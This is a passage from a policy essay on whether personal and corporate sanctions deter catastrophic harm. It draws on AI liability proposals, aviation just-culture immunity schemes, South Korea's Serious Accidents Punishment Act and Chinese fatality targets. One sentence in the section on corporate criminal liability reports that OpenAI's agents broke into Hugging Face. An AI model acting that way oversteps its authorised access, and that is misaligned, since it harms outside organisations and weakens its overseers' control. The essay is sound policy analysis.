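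Hamdani and Klement, writing after a conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that very harsh company penalties may discourage professional firms from looking for misconduct. Partners might reasonably prefer not to look if they would lose everything by finding it.

### The strict-liability bill and the corporate offence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes strict liability for AI disasters in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026. The bill would make developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations pay for catastrophic harm, however careful they had been. Harm is catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1bn of property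 damage within a year. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from liability.

Victims would then not have to prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development involves. If Ryan Calo is right about the courts, legislators would have to pass such a bill for this to happen. But he also told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

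The bill contains no sanction for officers. It does not cover passive investors or individual board members unless they have day-to-day authority over how the company develops or releases its models. Someone who controls the company and has that authority, such as a founder who runs the training programme, could count as a developer and be personally liable. A head of safety or a salaried research director without control of the company probably would not. The bill forbids contracts that make other people indemnify a developer, but it does not stop the company from indemnifying its founder.

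It does not require insurance or minimum assets either, so the $10bn company in the example would still leave out its safeguards. The ban on indemnification might make matters worse, because an insurance policy is a contract to indemnify, and a court that read the clause literally could refuse to enforce one. The drafters presumably had customers and suppliers in mind, and should make an exception for insurers.

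Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a criminal offence for companies instead. He wrote in Tech Policy Press after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which chose to work with OpenAI on repairs rather than sue. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. Running a system internally would count as deployment, so the offence could cover accidents during testing. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe took this structure from the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, partly because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards.

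One objection is that a company cannot go to prison, so a criminal fine deters it no more than an equally large civil payment would. Open Casebook raises this objection but adds that criminal procedure gives the authorities some advantages. Slabe's better answer is that a criminal court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and make it build a proper compliance programme under supervision. Such orders would affect a poor company as much as a rich one.

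Slabe leaves individuals out almost entirely. He cites the convictions of Dotterweich and Park, but only as precedents for separating the harmful act from fault. He expects a conviction to damage officers' careers and reputations, but that would happen only if the public and future employers knew which officers made the decision. The omission is a little surprising, because he says he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia that exposed officers to up to 25 years in prison. He doesn't explain why executives at AI companies should face less.

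Polinsky and Shavell would combine parts of both proposals. They recommend strict liability for the company, so that its prices reflect all the harm, and public penalties for negligent employees. Employees who take the required care then risk punishment only through a mistaken verdict. Because the state seldom has to carry out its threat, Polinsky and Shavell think even prison, which is expensive, may be worth threatening. They acknowledge that mistaken verdicts would make some people too cautious.

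### Just culture

Aviation specialists doubt that, for many errors, a person who fears a penalty will be more careful, as economists generally assume. A controller who mishears a call sign did not choose to do so, and the threat of a fine will not prevent the mistake, but it can discourage the controller from reporting it.

The British psychologist James Reason sets out this view in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). In the 1990s many organisations tried to create a "no-blame" culture. Reason thought this better than punishing everyone, because many unsafe acts are honest errors that even the best people make. But it did not address people who deliberately and repeatedly took dangerous risks, and gave managers no way to tell them apart from everyone else. A just culture protects honest errors and punishes a small number of unacceptable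 acts. Reason reports that aviation organisations which tried to make this distinction judged only about 10% of the acts contributing to bad events to be culpable. The figure is rough, and the organisations were judging their own staff, but it suggests that these exceptions would still leave most people largely protected when they report what they did.

Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen, who studied how organisations learn from incidents, state in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) that reporting falls sharply or stops when legal proceedings threaten to expose the people who contributed to a confidential system. They add that confidential reports are typically more candid than other kinds. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, similarly told the journalist Julian Moxon that prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture. It cited a 1998 incident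 in which a Delta Air Lines crew in Amsterdam had to abandon a take-off because another aircraft was in the way.

The strongest reply is that the threat of punishment can make people prepare better. A controller can't decide to hear correctly, but can decide not to work a second shift without sleep. The *Roadmap* quotes a commentary on American criminal law that makes this argument for punishing negligence. Whether the extra preparation is worth the lost reports depends on how many reports there are to lose, and the two best-known aviation reporting schemes give some idea of that number.

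### Immunity in the United States and Denmark

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. The space agency NASA runs the system. Reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than straight to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes.

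The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. It will then record the violation but waive the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and had no violation on record with the FAA in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and must not involve a crime or an accident or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The waiver can therefore protect a pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake, but not one who enters it deliberately.

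Denmark went further. In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers did not report incidents, and parliament took up the problem. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the new law took effect in August 2001. It requires controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports to report safety problems, and bars the authorities from prosecuting them on the basis of what they report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaching a reporter's confidentiality is an offence.

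A controller who reports more than 72 hours after the event loses the immunity, which also doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Unlike the American scheme, this one has no general exception for deliberate violations, so a controller who knowingly took a shortcut and reported it the next day would apparently be safe from punishment.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft pass closer together than the rules allow, rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Unless flying suddenly became much more dangerous, controllers must have been keeping quiet about most of these incidents before the law. The other new reports were about less serious events that controllers had hardly reported at all.

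Pilots' reports rose too, by more than 75%. In 2002 the Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, and about 24% of them concerned air traffic control. Many described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have ended up on a runway at the wrong time, and the authority and the companies responsible took action.

The law that granted immunity also made it an offence not to report, whereas reporting had previously been voluntary. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report by computer and set up a new department to investigate their reports. The figures don't show how much effect each change had. But controllers asked about confidentiality and punishment at the briefings, so immunity probably mattered to them. Nobody has shown from these figures that Danish flying became safer, which would be hard to do in a small country with very few crashes.

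### Executives who knowingly break the rules

To decide whether an act deserves punishment, Reason asks a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Had they been drinking or taking drugs? Did they knowingly break a safe procedure, and was that procedure workable? Would another person with the same training have done the same thing in the same situation? Reason calls the last question the substitution test, and if the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless. The *Roadmap* also uses four types of behaviour from the safety specialist David Marx, which can describe executives as well as pilots.

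| Behaviour | How an executive at an AI company might do it | Does just culture protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Misreads a figure in a test report | Yes |
| Negligence | Never asks whether a test environment has an outside link | Usually |
| Recklessness | Knows about the link and its dangers, and runs the test anyway to save a week | No |
| Deliberate violation | Orders staff to switch off a safeguard that they know the rules require | No |

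Just culture therefore does not protect an executive who knowingly breaks a safety rule. Don Blankenship, who received daily reports of violations at his mine, could not have used it as a defence. It may even strengthen the case against executives like him. If a miner skips a gas inspection because the schedule leaves no time for it, an investigator applying Reason's questions would look to the people who set the schedule rather than to the miner.

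Authorities disagree about whether to punish individuals for negligence. British regulators fined Carlos Abarca for failing to check a supplier's assurances, and American courts can convict a food executive who did not know about a rat infestation. Aviation authorities tend to require more serious fault. New Zealand's sets the threshold at recklessness, but it found that it could not fully convince pilots of this while the country's Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence. Polinsky and Shavell's proposal to penalise negligent employees would meet the same distrust from pilots.

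The conflict is smaller for executives than for pilots, because executives receive incident reports but rarely file them. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a near miss, whereas the regulator didn't need a confession to find the supplier's letter in Abarca's files. An executive's negligence also tends to involve decisions made over weeks, with time to ask questions, so the argument that penalties can't deter slips applies much less. A law could reasonably protect negligent engineers who report their mistakes and still penalise negligent executives.

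Someone still has to decide what counts as reckless. Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where it is drawn. After a disaster, an ordinary shortcut can look like an obvious risk, and a prosecutor under public pressure may see recklessness where other pilots would see normal practice. His objection is sound, but it is weaker when the rule was written down and the executive had received a warning before the accident. It also supports using independent judges with technical advice, a much smaller change than abolishing personal sanctions.

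Confidential reporting can make it hard to prove that an executive knew of a danger. The best evidence may be a report from an engineer, which a law like Denmark's forbids the authorities to disclose. If investigators could use the report freely, the engineer might not write it. The sensible compromise is to let investigators prove that the executive received the report, but to hide the engineer's name and forbid any use of the report against the engineer. This would not work perfectly in a small team, where everyone can guess who wrote what. Executives might also discourage reports that could later prove what they knew, so the law would have to penalise that.

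Immunity is harder to justify for executives who report themselves than for air traffic controllers. A company may earn a great deal from releasing a system without the required safeguards before it confesses, whereas a controller earns nothing from letting two aircraft pass too close. Admati and colleagues find that large discounts for companies that report themselves can increase total harm, because they make it more profitable to break the law before reporting. The same reasoning applies to an executive with a large bonus at stake. The American waiver avoids this problem by covering only inadvertent violations. An AI law that borrowed from aviation should include that condition, even if it followed the Danish model in every other respect.

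## Do personal sanctions reduce serious accidents?

Supporters of prosecution expect fewer deaths once chief executives fear prison. Since January 2022, chief executives in South Korea have faced possible imprisonment after a single workplace death under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. This is the best test available because the Act applied to large employers two years before small ones and still exempts the smallest, so researchers can compare employers that were covered with those that were not. The results so far are disappointing for supporters, but courts had convicted hardly anyone in the years that researchers have studied most closely.

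### Whom the Act covers

The Act applies to the person who represents a business and has general authority over it, or to someone with a similar level of responsibility for safety. It also covers the heads of ministries, local governments and public institutions. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), lists four duties. The responsible person must:

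- set up and run a safety management system, with enough staff and money to prevent accidents
- plan how to stop an accident from happening again, and carry out the plan
- comply when the authorities order the business to correct a danger
- take the managerial steps that the business needs to follow other safety laws.

These are duties to manage safety, so a chief executive can break the law without visiting the place where somebody dies. If the company controls the site, the duties extend to contractors' workers, so a builder can't avoid them by subcontracting dangerous jobs.

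If a breach leads to a death, the penalty is at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $680,000), or both. The one-year minimum does not guarantee time in prison, because the judge may impose only the fine or suspend the prison term. For serious injuries and occupational diseases, the maximum is seven years in prison or a fine of 100 million won. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won after a death, and victims can claim up to five times their losses if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

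The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 staff and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It has covered smaller ones since 27 January 2024, but businesses with fewer than five staff remain exempt. The Financial News' *Exception under Serious Accidents Law* (2026) reports a Supreme Court ruling that staff at all of a company's sites count towards the 50, so a small factory owned by a larger company had no grace period.

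*중대재해처벌법 50인(억) 미만 적용유예 연장의 문제점과 민주노총 투쟁 계획* (2023), a briefing from KCTU, one of South Korea's main union federations, points out that harm triggers the sanction. An older law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, sets the detailed safety rules for particular kinds of work.

### The first two years

Park, Woo and Lee published the most direct test in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*. They applied difference-in-differences to national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023, comparing the change at businesses the Act covered with the change at businesses it did not yet cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the Act injuries fell from 10 to 8 per 1,000 workers at large employers and from 12 to 11 at small ones. The estimated effect of the Act would be the difference between the two falls, 1 injury per 1,000 workers. This assumes that without the Act both groups would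 have changed by the same amount.

The research found no statistically significant national fall in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease rates fell significantly in construction, but I hesitate to credit the Act with that.

Many such diseases take years to develop. The study also compared three outcomes across several industries, and if it made a dozen comparisons, there is about a 17% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

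The finding on deaths is also weaker than it sounds, because deaths are rare. Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports 644 deaths in 2022 and 598 in 2023. Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) gives an average of 371 a year at smaller workplaces over the same period, which leaves about 250 a year at larger ones. If earlier years were similar, random variation could hide a fall of up to about 13% at larger workplaces, or a little over 30 deaths a year.

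Another problem is that the Act may have affected the comparison group, small businesses. They had known since 2021 that it would apply to them in 2024, and some may have prepared early. Large companies also had to protect their contractors' workers, many of whom presumably worked for small businesses. Both effects would make the Act look less effective than it was. Above all, the study ends in 2023, and a court first sent a chief executive to prison under the Act in April of that year. The study therefore mostly measures how executives reacted to a new law before they had seen much enforcement.

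### 1,252 cases, few prison terms

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, the parliament's research office, published a survey of all 1,252 cases under the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 917 of them, or 73%, were still under investigation. The average fine was 72.8 million won, about $49,000. The courts were also much more lenient than usual.

| | Cases under the Act | Criminal cases generally |
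|---|---|---|
| Acquittals | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Suspended sentences | 85.7% | 36.5% |

The fines probably fell mostly on companies. Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* covers the first 22 rulings. Courts fined the company in all 22 and sent three chief executives to prison for one or two years. One company paid 2 billion won. The others paid an average of 63 million won, little more than 1% of the maximum.

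A rough calculation suggests that the threat of prison was small. The KCTU briefing puts the chance of a fatal accident at a small or medium-sized business at between 0.01% and 0.3%, apparently per year. At most 27% of cases had got past the investigation by August 2025, and the courts suspended all but about 14% of prison sentences. If the chance of an accident is 0.3% and every case that gets past the investigation ends in a prison sentence, the head of such a business has about a 1 in 9,000 chance each year of actually going to prison. Investigation and disgrace also do harm, and far more people face them, but such a small risk of prison is unlikely to persuade anyone to rebuild a factory.

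South Korea barely applied the law in its first years, so a study of those years can show little about what vigorous prosecution would achieve. Weak enforcement is only a partial defence of the law, because some of the difficulty of enforcing it comes from its design. Prosecutors have to link a management failure to a particular death, often through several layers of staff.

The first case under the Act concerned a quarry belonging to Sampyo Industries, which collapsed two days after the law took effect. Prosecutors accused the chairman, Jeong Do-won, of approving a dangerous digging method to produce more stone. Four years later, a court acquitted him because the evidence did not prove that he had done so and because a separate chief executive ran the company's safety organisation and budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence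 Reductions*. Prosecutors have appealed.

Other causes of weak enforcement are easier to fix. The research service's director called for sentencing guidelines and a joint team of prosecutors, police and labour officials to clear the backlog. Bizhankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines* reports that the Sentencing Commission decided against drafting guidelines in June 2025, partly because there were too few precedents, but the lawyer Jeong (2026) writes that it has since begun drafting them. Prosecutions have also increased sharply. Herald Business reports that prosecutors indicted 185 people in 2025, up from 12 in 2022, and that courts sentenced 100 people in 2025, up from 28 in 2023. If the Act deters, the effect should be easier to see from 2025 onwards.

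### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024, five months after the Act began to apply to small businesses, a fire killed 23 workers at Aricell, a maker of lithium batteries. Batteries at the factory had exploded three times between late 2021 and early 2022, and again two days before the fire. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports the prosecutors' account that Aricell nevertheless moved batteries from the same production run into the workshop and stacked them. The company's written rules for assessing risks did not specifically address the danger of lithium, and it had carried out no assessment since 2023.

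In September 2025 a court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison. An appeals court cut this to four years in April 2026. *South Korean court cuts jail time for battery CEO* (The Star, 2026) reports that the judges saw too little evidence that Park had meant to evade liability under the Act, and that they took a collective settlement into account. They also read the rules on emergency exits narrowly. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the four years on 20 October 2026, along with seven years for Park's son, a senior manager, and a fine of 800 million won for the company.

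Four years is still much longer than the first prison terms under the Act. But the son, whom prosecutors had charged with negligently causing the deaths, got three years more than the father, who was the kind of person the Act was written to hold responsible. Reducing sentences for settlements also weakens the threat for anyone who can afford to settle.

The ruling may do more for deterrence by making the law clearer. The Supreme Court explained for the first time that the responsible person is whoever actually runs the business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. It also held that a risk assessment that ignores the main danger of the business does not satisfy the Act, so chief executives now have less reason to hope that a generic safety manual will protect them.

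We can't judge from one fire whether the Act deters, since nobody can count the fires it may have prevented. The national figures at least count the fires that happened, and would be lower if the Act prevented others.

### Small workplaces and the construction slump

The research service found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 staff. The Act began to cover those workplaces in January 2024, so the timing suggests it may have helped. Herald Business reports that average yearly deaths at smaller workplaces fell from 371 in 2022–2023 to 345 in 2024–2025 (7%). The lawyer Jeong gives total deaths of 589 for 2024 and 605 for 2025. Subtracting deaths at smaller workplaces leaves an average of 252 a year at larger ones, almost the same as in 2022–2023. Average yearly deaths at smaller workplaces therefore fell by about 28 relative to larger ones.

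This crude difference-in-differences comparison favours the Act. One weakness is that the group of smaller workplaces probably includes some that the Act exempts. Herald Business counts 59 deaths in the group in the first quarter of 2026, the same number that The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026) gives for all workplaces with fewer than 50 staff.

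The other weakness is that construction, the deadliest industry, went into a slump. Bizhankook's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* gives figures for deaths, jobs and building starts, but how dangerous the work appears depends on whether deaths are divided by jobs or by building starts.

| Construction | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 341 | 276 | −19% |
| Deaths per 10,000 workers | 1.61 | 1.34 | −17% |
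| Deaths per 1,000 building starts | 2.24 | 2.53 | +13% |

The rate per worker is the better measure, because workers on a large building remain at risk for years after construction starts. Construction jobs fell by less than 3% over these two years, so a smaller workforce can't by itself explain the fall in deaths. The slump could still have reduced deaths in other ways, for example if builders were under less pressure to rush or kept their most experienced workers.

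But the timing of the fall in construction deaths isn't good evidence that the Act reduced them either. Deaths fell by 11% in 2023, before the Act was extended to small sites, and by 9% in 2024, after the extension. There was no clear trend at the 20 largest builders, which the Act had covered since 2022. The law firm Daeryun cites government figures of 33 deaths at these builders in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024.

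The extension may have saved some lives at small workplaces. On these figures it is also quite possible that it saved none.

### The record low of 2026

Deaths then fell much faster. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) puts deaths in the first nine months of the year at 510 in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026. The 20% fall in 2026 followed the sharp rise in prosecutions, as supporters of the Act would expect.

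The breakdown by size suggests a different conclusion, at least for the first half of the year. The figures below come from Jeong (2026), *Workplace deaths hit record low in first half of year*, with the 2025 numbers calculated from the percentage changes.

| Staff at the workplace | Deaths, first half of 2025 | Deaths, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 (exempt from the Act) | 88 | 67 | −24% |
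| 5 to 49 | 88 | 79 | −10% |
| 50 or more | 111 | 107 | −4% |

If fear of the Act had caused the fall, deaths should have fallen most where it applies. Instead the exempt workplaces accounted for 21 of the 34 fewer deaths. (Herald Business reports that deaths at exempt workplaces had risen in 2025, from 88 to 116 over the whole year. That is hard to square with 88 in the first half alone, so the two counts probably use different definitions.)

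In the third quarter, however, deaths at workplaces with 50 or more staff roughly halved, from 71 to 36. The Act had applied to these workplaces for more than four years, so its existence alone cannot explain the sudden drop. Executives may finally have noticed the prosecutions, but chance can also greatly affect the number of deaths in a single quarter.

The labour ministry attributes the drop in deaths to more inspections, especially of small and dangerous workplaces. This explanation fits the figures better than fear of prison does. Inspectors can visit businesses that are exempt from the Act, and they can see a missing guard rail from the street. Deaths fell by 91 in the first nine months, and fatal falls accounted for 75 of that drop. Deaths in manufacturing rose by 11% over the same period, mainly because a factory fire killed 14 people and an explosion killed five.

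The construction slump has also continued. Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나* (2026) reports that the number of construction workers with employment insurance had fallen for 38 months in a row. The ministry replies that the number of construction sites rose. Kim Sung-hee, a labour scholar at Korea University, thinks both policy and the slump contributed to the fall in deaths, which seems right.

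South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has lost faith in punishment after accidents and told his cabinet in October 2026 that it has little effect. He said the state should crack down on businesses that neglect safety measures, before anyone is hurt. He also wants companies that profit from such neglect to pay more than they gained. On 1 October the National Assembly had approved fines of up to 5% of a company's operating profit, according to The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths* (2026). But this fine also comes after the harm, because it applies only once three workers have died within a year.

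### When managers are careful and workers are not

*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) may help explain why the Act has had so little visible effect. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do, to show that heavier liability for employers and executives does not guarantee fewer accidents. The result depends on how much control employers and executives have over their workers.

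An invented example shows one way this could happen. A builder decides whether to install guard rails, and a roofer decides whether to wear a harness. The harness is a nuisance, so the roofer wears it only if it cuts the yearly risk of a fatal fall by at least 2 percentage points.

| | Roofer wears the harness | Roofer does not |
|---|---|---|
| No guard rails | 1% | 4% |
| Guard rails | 0.5% | 1.5% |

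Under a weak law, the builder saves money by not installing the rails. The harness then cuts the risk by 3 points, to 1%, so the roofer wears it. Under a harsh law, the builder installs the rails. The harness would then cut the risk by only 1 point, so the roofer doesn't wear it, and the risk rises to 1.5% even though the builder is taking more care.

If the builder can make the roofer wear the harness, the risk falls to 0.5% and the harsh law works as intended. So liability at the top should help most where managers closely supervise the work, and least where they rely on subcontractors they rarely see, as is often the case in construction.

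The example holds only if workers become much less careful when their employer takes more care, and people who could die from a fall may not. Nobody seems to have measured whether Korean workers do. There is better evidence of a simpler problem, that some of the executives' extra care never reaches the site. Large builders appointed chief safety officers and set up new safety departments after the Act, but Choi Myeong-ki, a professor quoted by Bizhankook, says these exist on paper and do not work properly on building sites.

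### Press releases, coal mines and political connections

Research on companies in other countries also gives little support to punishment on its own. The review by Simpson and colleagues found that punitive sanctions had no significant effect. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and others, found that combining measures such as inspections, penalties and advice reduced offending more consistently. Few of the studies looked at serious accidents, so this evidence is only a rough guide to them.

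Publicity may do more than personal sanctions to reduce serious accidents. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which in 2009 began to issue a press release whenever its penalties against a workplace passed a cut-off, usually $40,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cut-off are probably much alike, so the study compared what happened near each to estimate the effect of a press release. After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The paper estimates that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

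This is stronger evidence than anything from South Korea, because whether a company fell just above or just below the cut-off was close to random. But the press releases named the company and its violations, not the responsible manager. Managers who read them may have worried more about their company's reputation, customers or relations with staff than about their own careers. Johnson's data don't show whether naming the manager would have an additional effect, but a regulator could test this.

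China has the most dramatic record, with official coal mine deaths falling from almost 7,000 in 2002 to 316 in 2019. Officials had obvious reasons to understate deaths, but Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that concealment almost certainly can't account for the improvement.

The cause of the fall is much less clear. Wright says economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's financial health were important. Miners with better jobs elsewhere can refuse to enter a dangerous pit, and a profitable mine can afford ventilation. But he considers state commitment and policy central to the speed and size of the fall. That policy included both sanctioning officials and closing thousands of small mines, which were far more dangerous than large ones, and the national total cannot separate their effects.

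*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) comes closer to isolating the effect of sanctions on officials. It studied listed Chinese companies between 2008 and 2013, and counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had previously held a high government post. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers elsewhere. The pattern also held within the same company as connected executives came and went, so it is not just because some companies do more dangerous work.

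The most likely explanation is that inspectors left connected companies alone. Fisman and Wang found no public reports of major safety audits at these companies, compared with a rate of just under 5% at similar unconnected companies. The protection seems to have ended after a fatal accident. Connected companies' share prices fell by up to 9% relative to others over the next 30 trading days, and the connected executives often left within a year.

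Provinces then began to make officials' promotion depend on keeping deaths within a set limit. Because they adopted the rule at different times, and 11 of the 31 still had not by mid-2014, death rates could be compared with and without it. Death rates were lower where the rule applied, mainly at connected companies.

Fisman and Wang explain this with a model in which an official weighs the trouble of inspecting a company against the damage that deaths would do to the official's career. Suppose inspecting a connected company causes the official 10 units of trouble, inspecting an unconnected one causes 3, and the expected career damage from not inspecting a company is 6. The official inspects only the unconnected company. If the promotion rule raises the expected career damage to 12, the official inspects both. Nothing changes at the unconnected company, which was already inspected, but the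 connected company has to start obeying the law.

This is the best evidence that a personal sanction has reduced deaths, and it favours career penalties for supervising officials over prison for executives. It is only suggestive, as Fisman and Wang acknowledge, because provinces chose when to adopt the rule and those with more coal mining were more likely to adopt it. It also relies on reported deaths, which officials under such a rule have reason to hide.

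### A trial that could settle it

Nobody has separated the effect of threatening individuals with sanctions from the effect of inspecting and fining the company. A government could do so with a randomised trial that assigned similar workplaces to three groups. The first would carry on as usual, and the second would get extra inspections with fines for the company. The third would get the same inspections and company fines, plus a small personal fine for the chief executive whenever an inspector found a serious breach. The difference in serious accidents between the second and third groups would be the effect of the personal fine.

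The trial would need a measure of safety that the businesses could not manipulate. Death registers and hospital admissions would be better than employers' own reports. Inspectors from outside the area could also make unannounced visits to check for breaches.

The trial would also have to be very large. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from the personal fine, it would need about 350 deaths in the group without the fine. That is about as many as occur in a year at all South Korean workplaces with fewer than 50 staff. Even if the government enrolled all of these workplaces and split them between only the second and third groups, the trial would take two years. A smaller trial could measure serious injuries and breaches, which are much more common, but the effect on deaths would have to be inferred.

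No government has announced such a trial, but researchers could learn a good deal in South Korea without one. Since 2024 the Act has covered businesses with five or more staff, so researchers could compare businesses just above and below that threshold, after checking whether owners had kept their staff at four to avoid the Act. If courts assign cases to judges at random, some chief executives go to prison mainly because they were assigned a strict judge. Researchers could then check whether accidents fall among those executives' local competitors, much as Johnson did with press releases.

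They should start soon, because the new fines on company profits take effect in April 2027. After that, it will be harder to tell whether large employers are responding to the fines or to the risk of personal sanctions.

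## Do they make people hide incidents or stop working?

The death figures from South Korea and China depend on honest reporting, and some of the people who report them face a sanction if the numbers are high. Fear of a sanction may make them more careful, but it may also lead them to hide incidents, give up on work that can no longer help their careers, or spend their time on documents that will protect them later. There is evidence for all three of these harms, but it is much better for the first two.

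### Deaths just below the ceiling

In February 2004 China's work safety agency set each province a ceiling on total accidental deaths, along with separate ceilings for categories such as coal mining, railways, road traffic and fires. The agency aimed to cut deaths nationally by 2.5% in the first year. Provincial officials who exceeded a ceiling risked their promotion, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed each province's deaths next to its ceilings. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

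Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tested whether these reports were believable. They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a result of 1 means that the province reported exactly as many deaths as its ceiling allowed. Accidents depend partly on luck, so governors can't control the exact number of deaths. If provinces reported honestly, results just above 1 should be about as common as results just below it.

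Death totals just over the ceiling were far rarer than totals just under it. For overall deaths, the estimated drop at the ceiling was 2.72, and chance alone would produce a drop that large less than once in a thousand tries. The paper doesn't give a unit, but this test normally reports a difference in logarithms. If it does here, totals just under the ceiling were about 15 times as common as totals just over it. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview about the research, Fisman gave the example of provincial leaders making sure to get 1,300 deaths and not 1,301.

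The timing is also suspicious. At the end of September, coal mining was the only category with a similar break at three-quarters of the ceiling. In the others, the break did not appear until the last three months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

Genuine safety measures, such as a province near its limit in November closing its most dangerous mines until January, are unlikely to explain why the counts stopped so close to the limits. Road accidents caused nearly 80% of the deaths, and the average province reported about eight accidental deaths a day, so even a governor who spent all December on safety could hardly have controlled the total that precisely.

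Officials had easier ways to lower the count. A traffic death counted towards the road ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, so officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. Some also left out deaths at unlicensed companies. In 2007 the safety agency told them to count these deaths, but its note was not legally binding. Fisman said in the interview that he was claiming only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. The breaks were smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are probably harder to hide or reclassify.

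Reported deaths alone cannot show how much of the improvement was real. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 reports 1,299 deaths, after 1,500 the year before. It may have cut actual deaths to 1,310 and reclassified 11, or it may have had 1,500 deaths again and reclassified 201. Fisman and Wang accept that they cannot tell these cases apart, and that real safety improvements may have happened alongside the manipulation.

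Some provinces went further and made city officials' promotion depend on local ceilings. In their summary, Fisman and Wang report larger declines in accidental deaths in these provinces, but their detailed results are weaker. Across 15 provinces that adopted such a rule during the study, the rule was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points, from 19%, in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, and the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. They found no significant effect on how high deaths were relative to the ceiling. The rule may also have made cheating easier, because it gave city and provincial officials a shared interest in a low total.

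Fisman and Wang's earlier study of individual companies is more encouraging. They found that the promotion rule was associated with lower death rates mainly at politically connected companies. Cheating would explain this pattern only if officials hid deaths mainly at those companies. That is possible, but it seems more likely that officials started inspecting those companies.

In *Death versus GDP!* (China Quarterly, 2012), Chan and Gao describe dishonest reporting under the fatality targets but still call the targets a prudent response to an older system that left responsibility for safety unclear. Both judgments can be right if officials hid some deaths and prevented others.

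Coal mining in China suggests that people hid deaths but that mines also became safer. Geng and Saleh (2015), in *Challenging the emerging narrative*, estimate that the true number of coal mining deaths may have been five times the official one. If that were still so in 2019, the official 316 deaths would really have been about 1,580, which is less than a quarter of the almost 7,000 that China admitted to in 2002. For concealment to explain the whole improvement, the true figure for 2019 would have to be at least about 22 times the official one, and higher still if deaths were also hidden in 2002. Wright is therefore probably right that the improvement was real, even if the official figures are much too low.

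### The Lijiawa mine

Reclassifying a death requires a form and a colleague willing to help. Officials have also managed to hide a mine explosion, which requires far more people.

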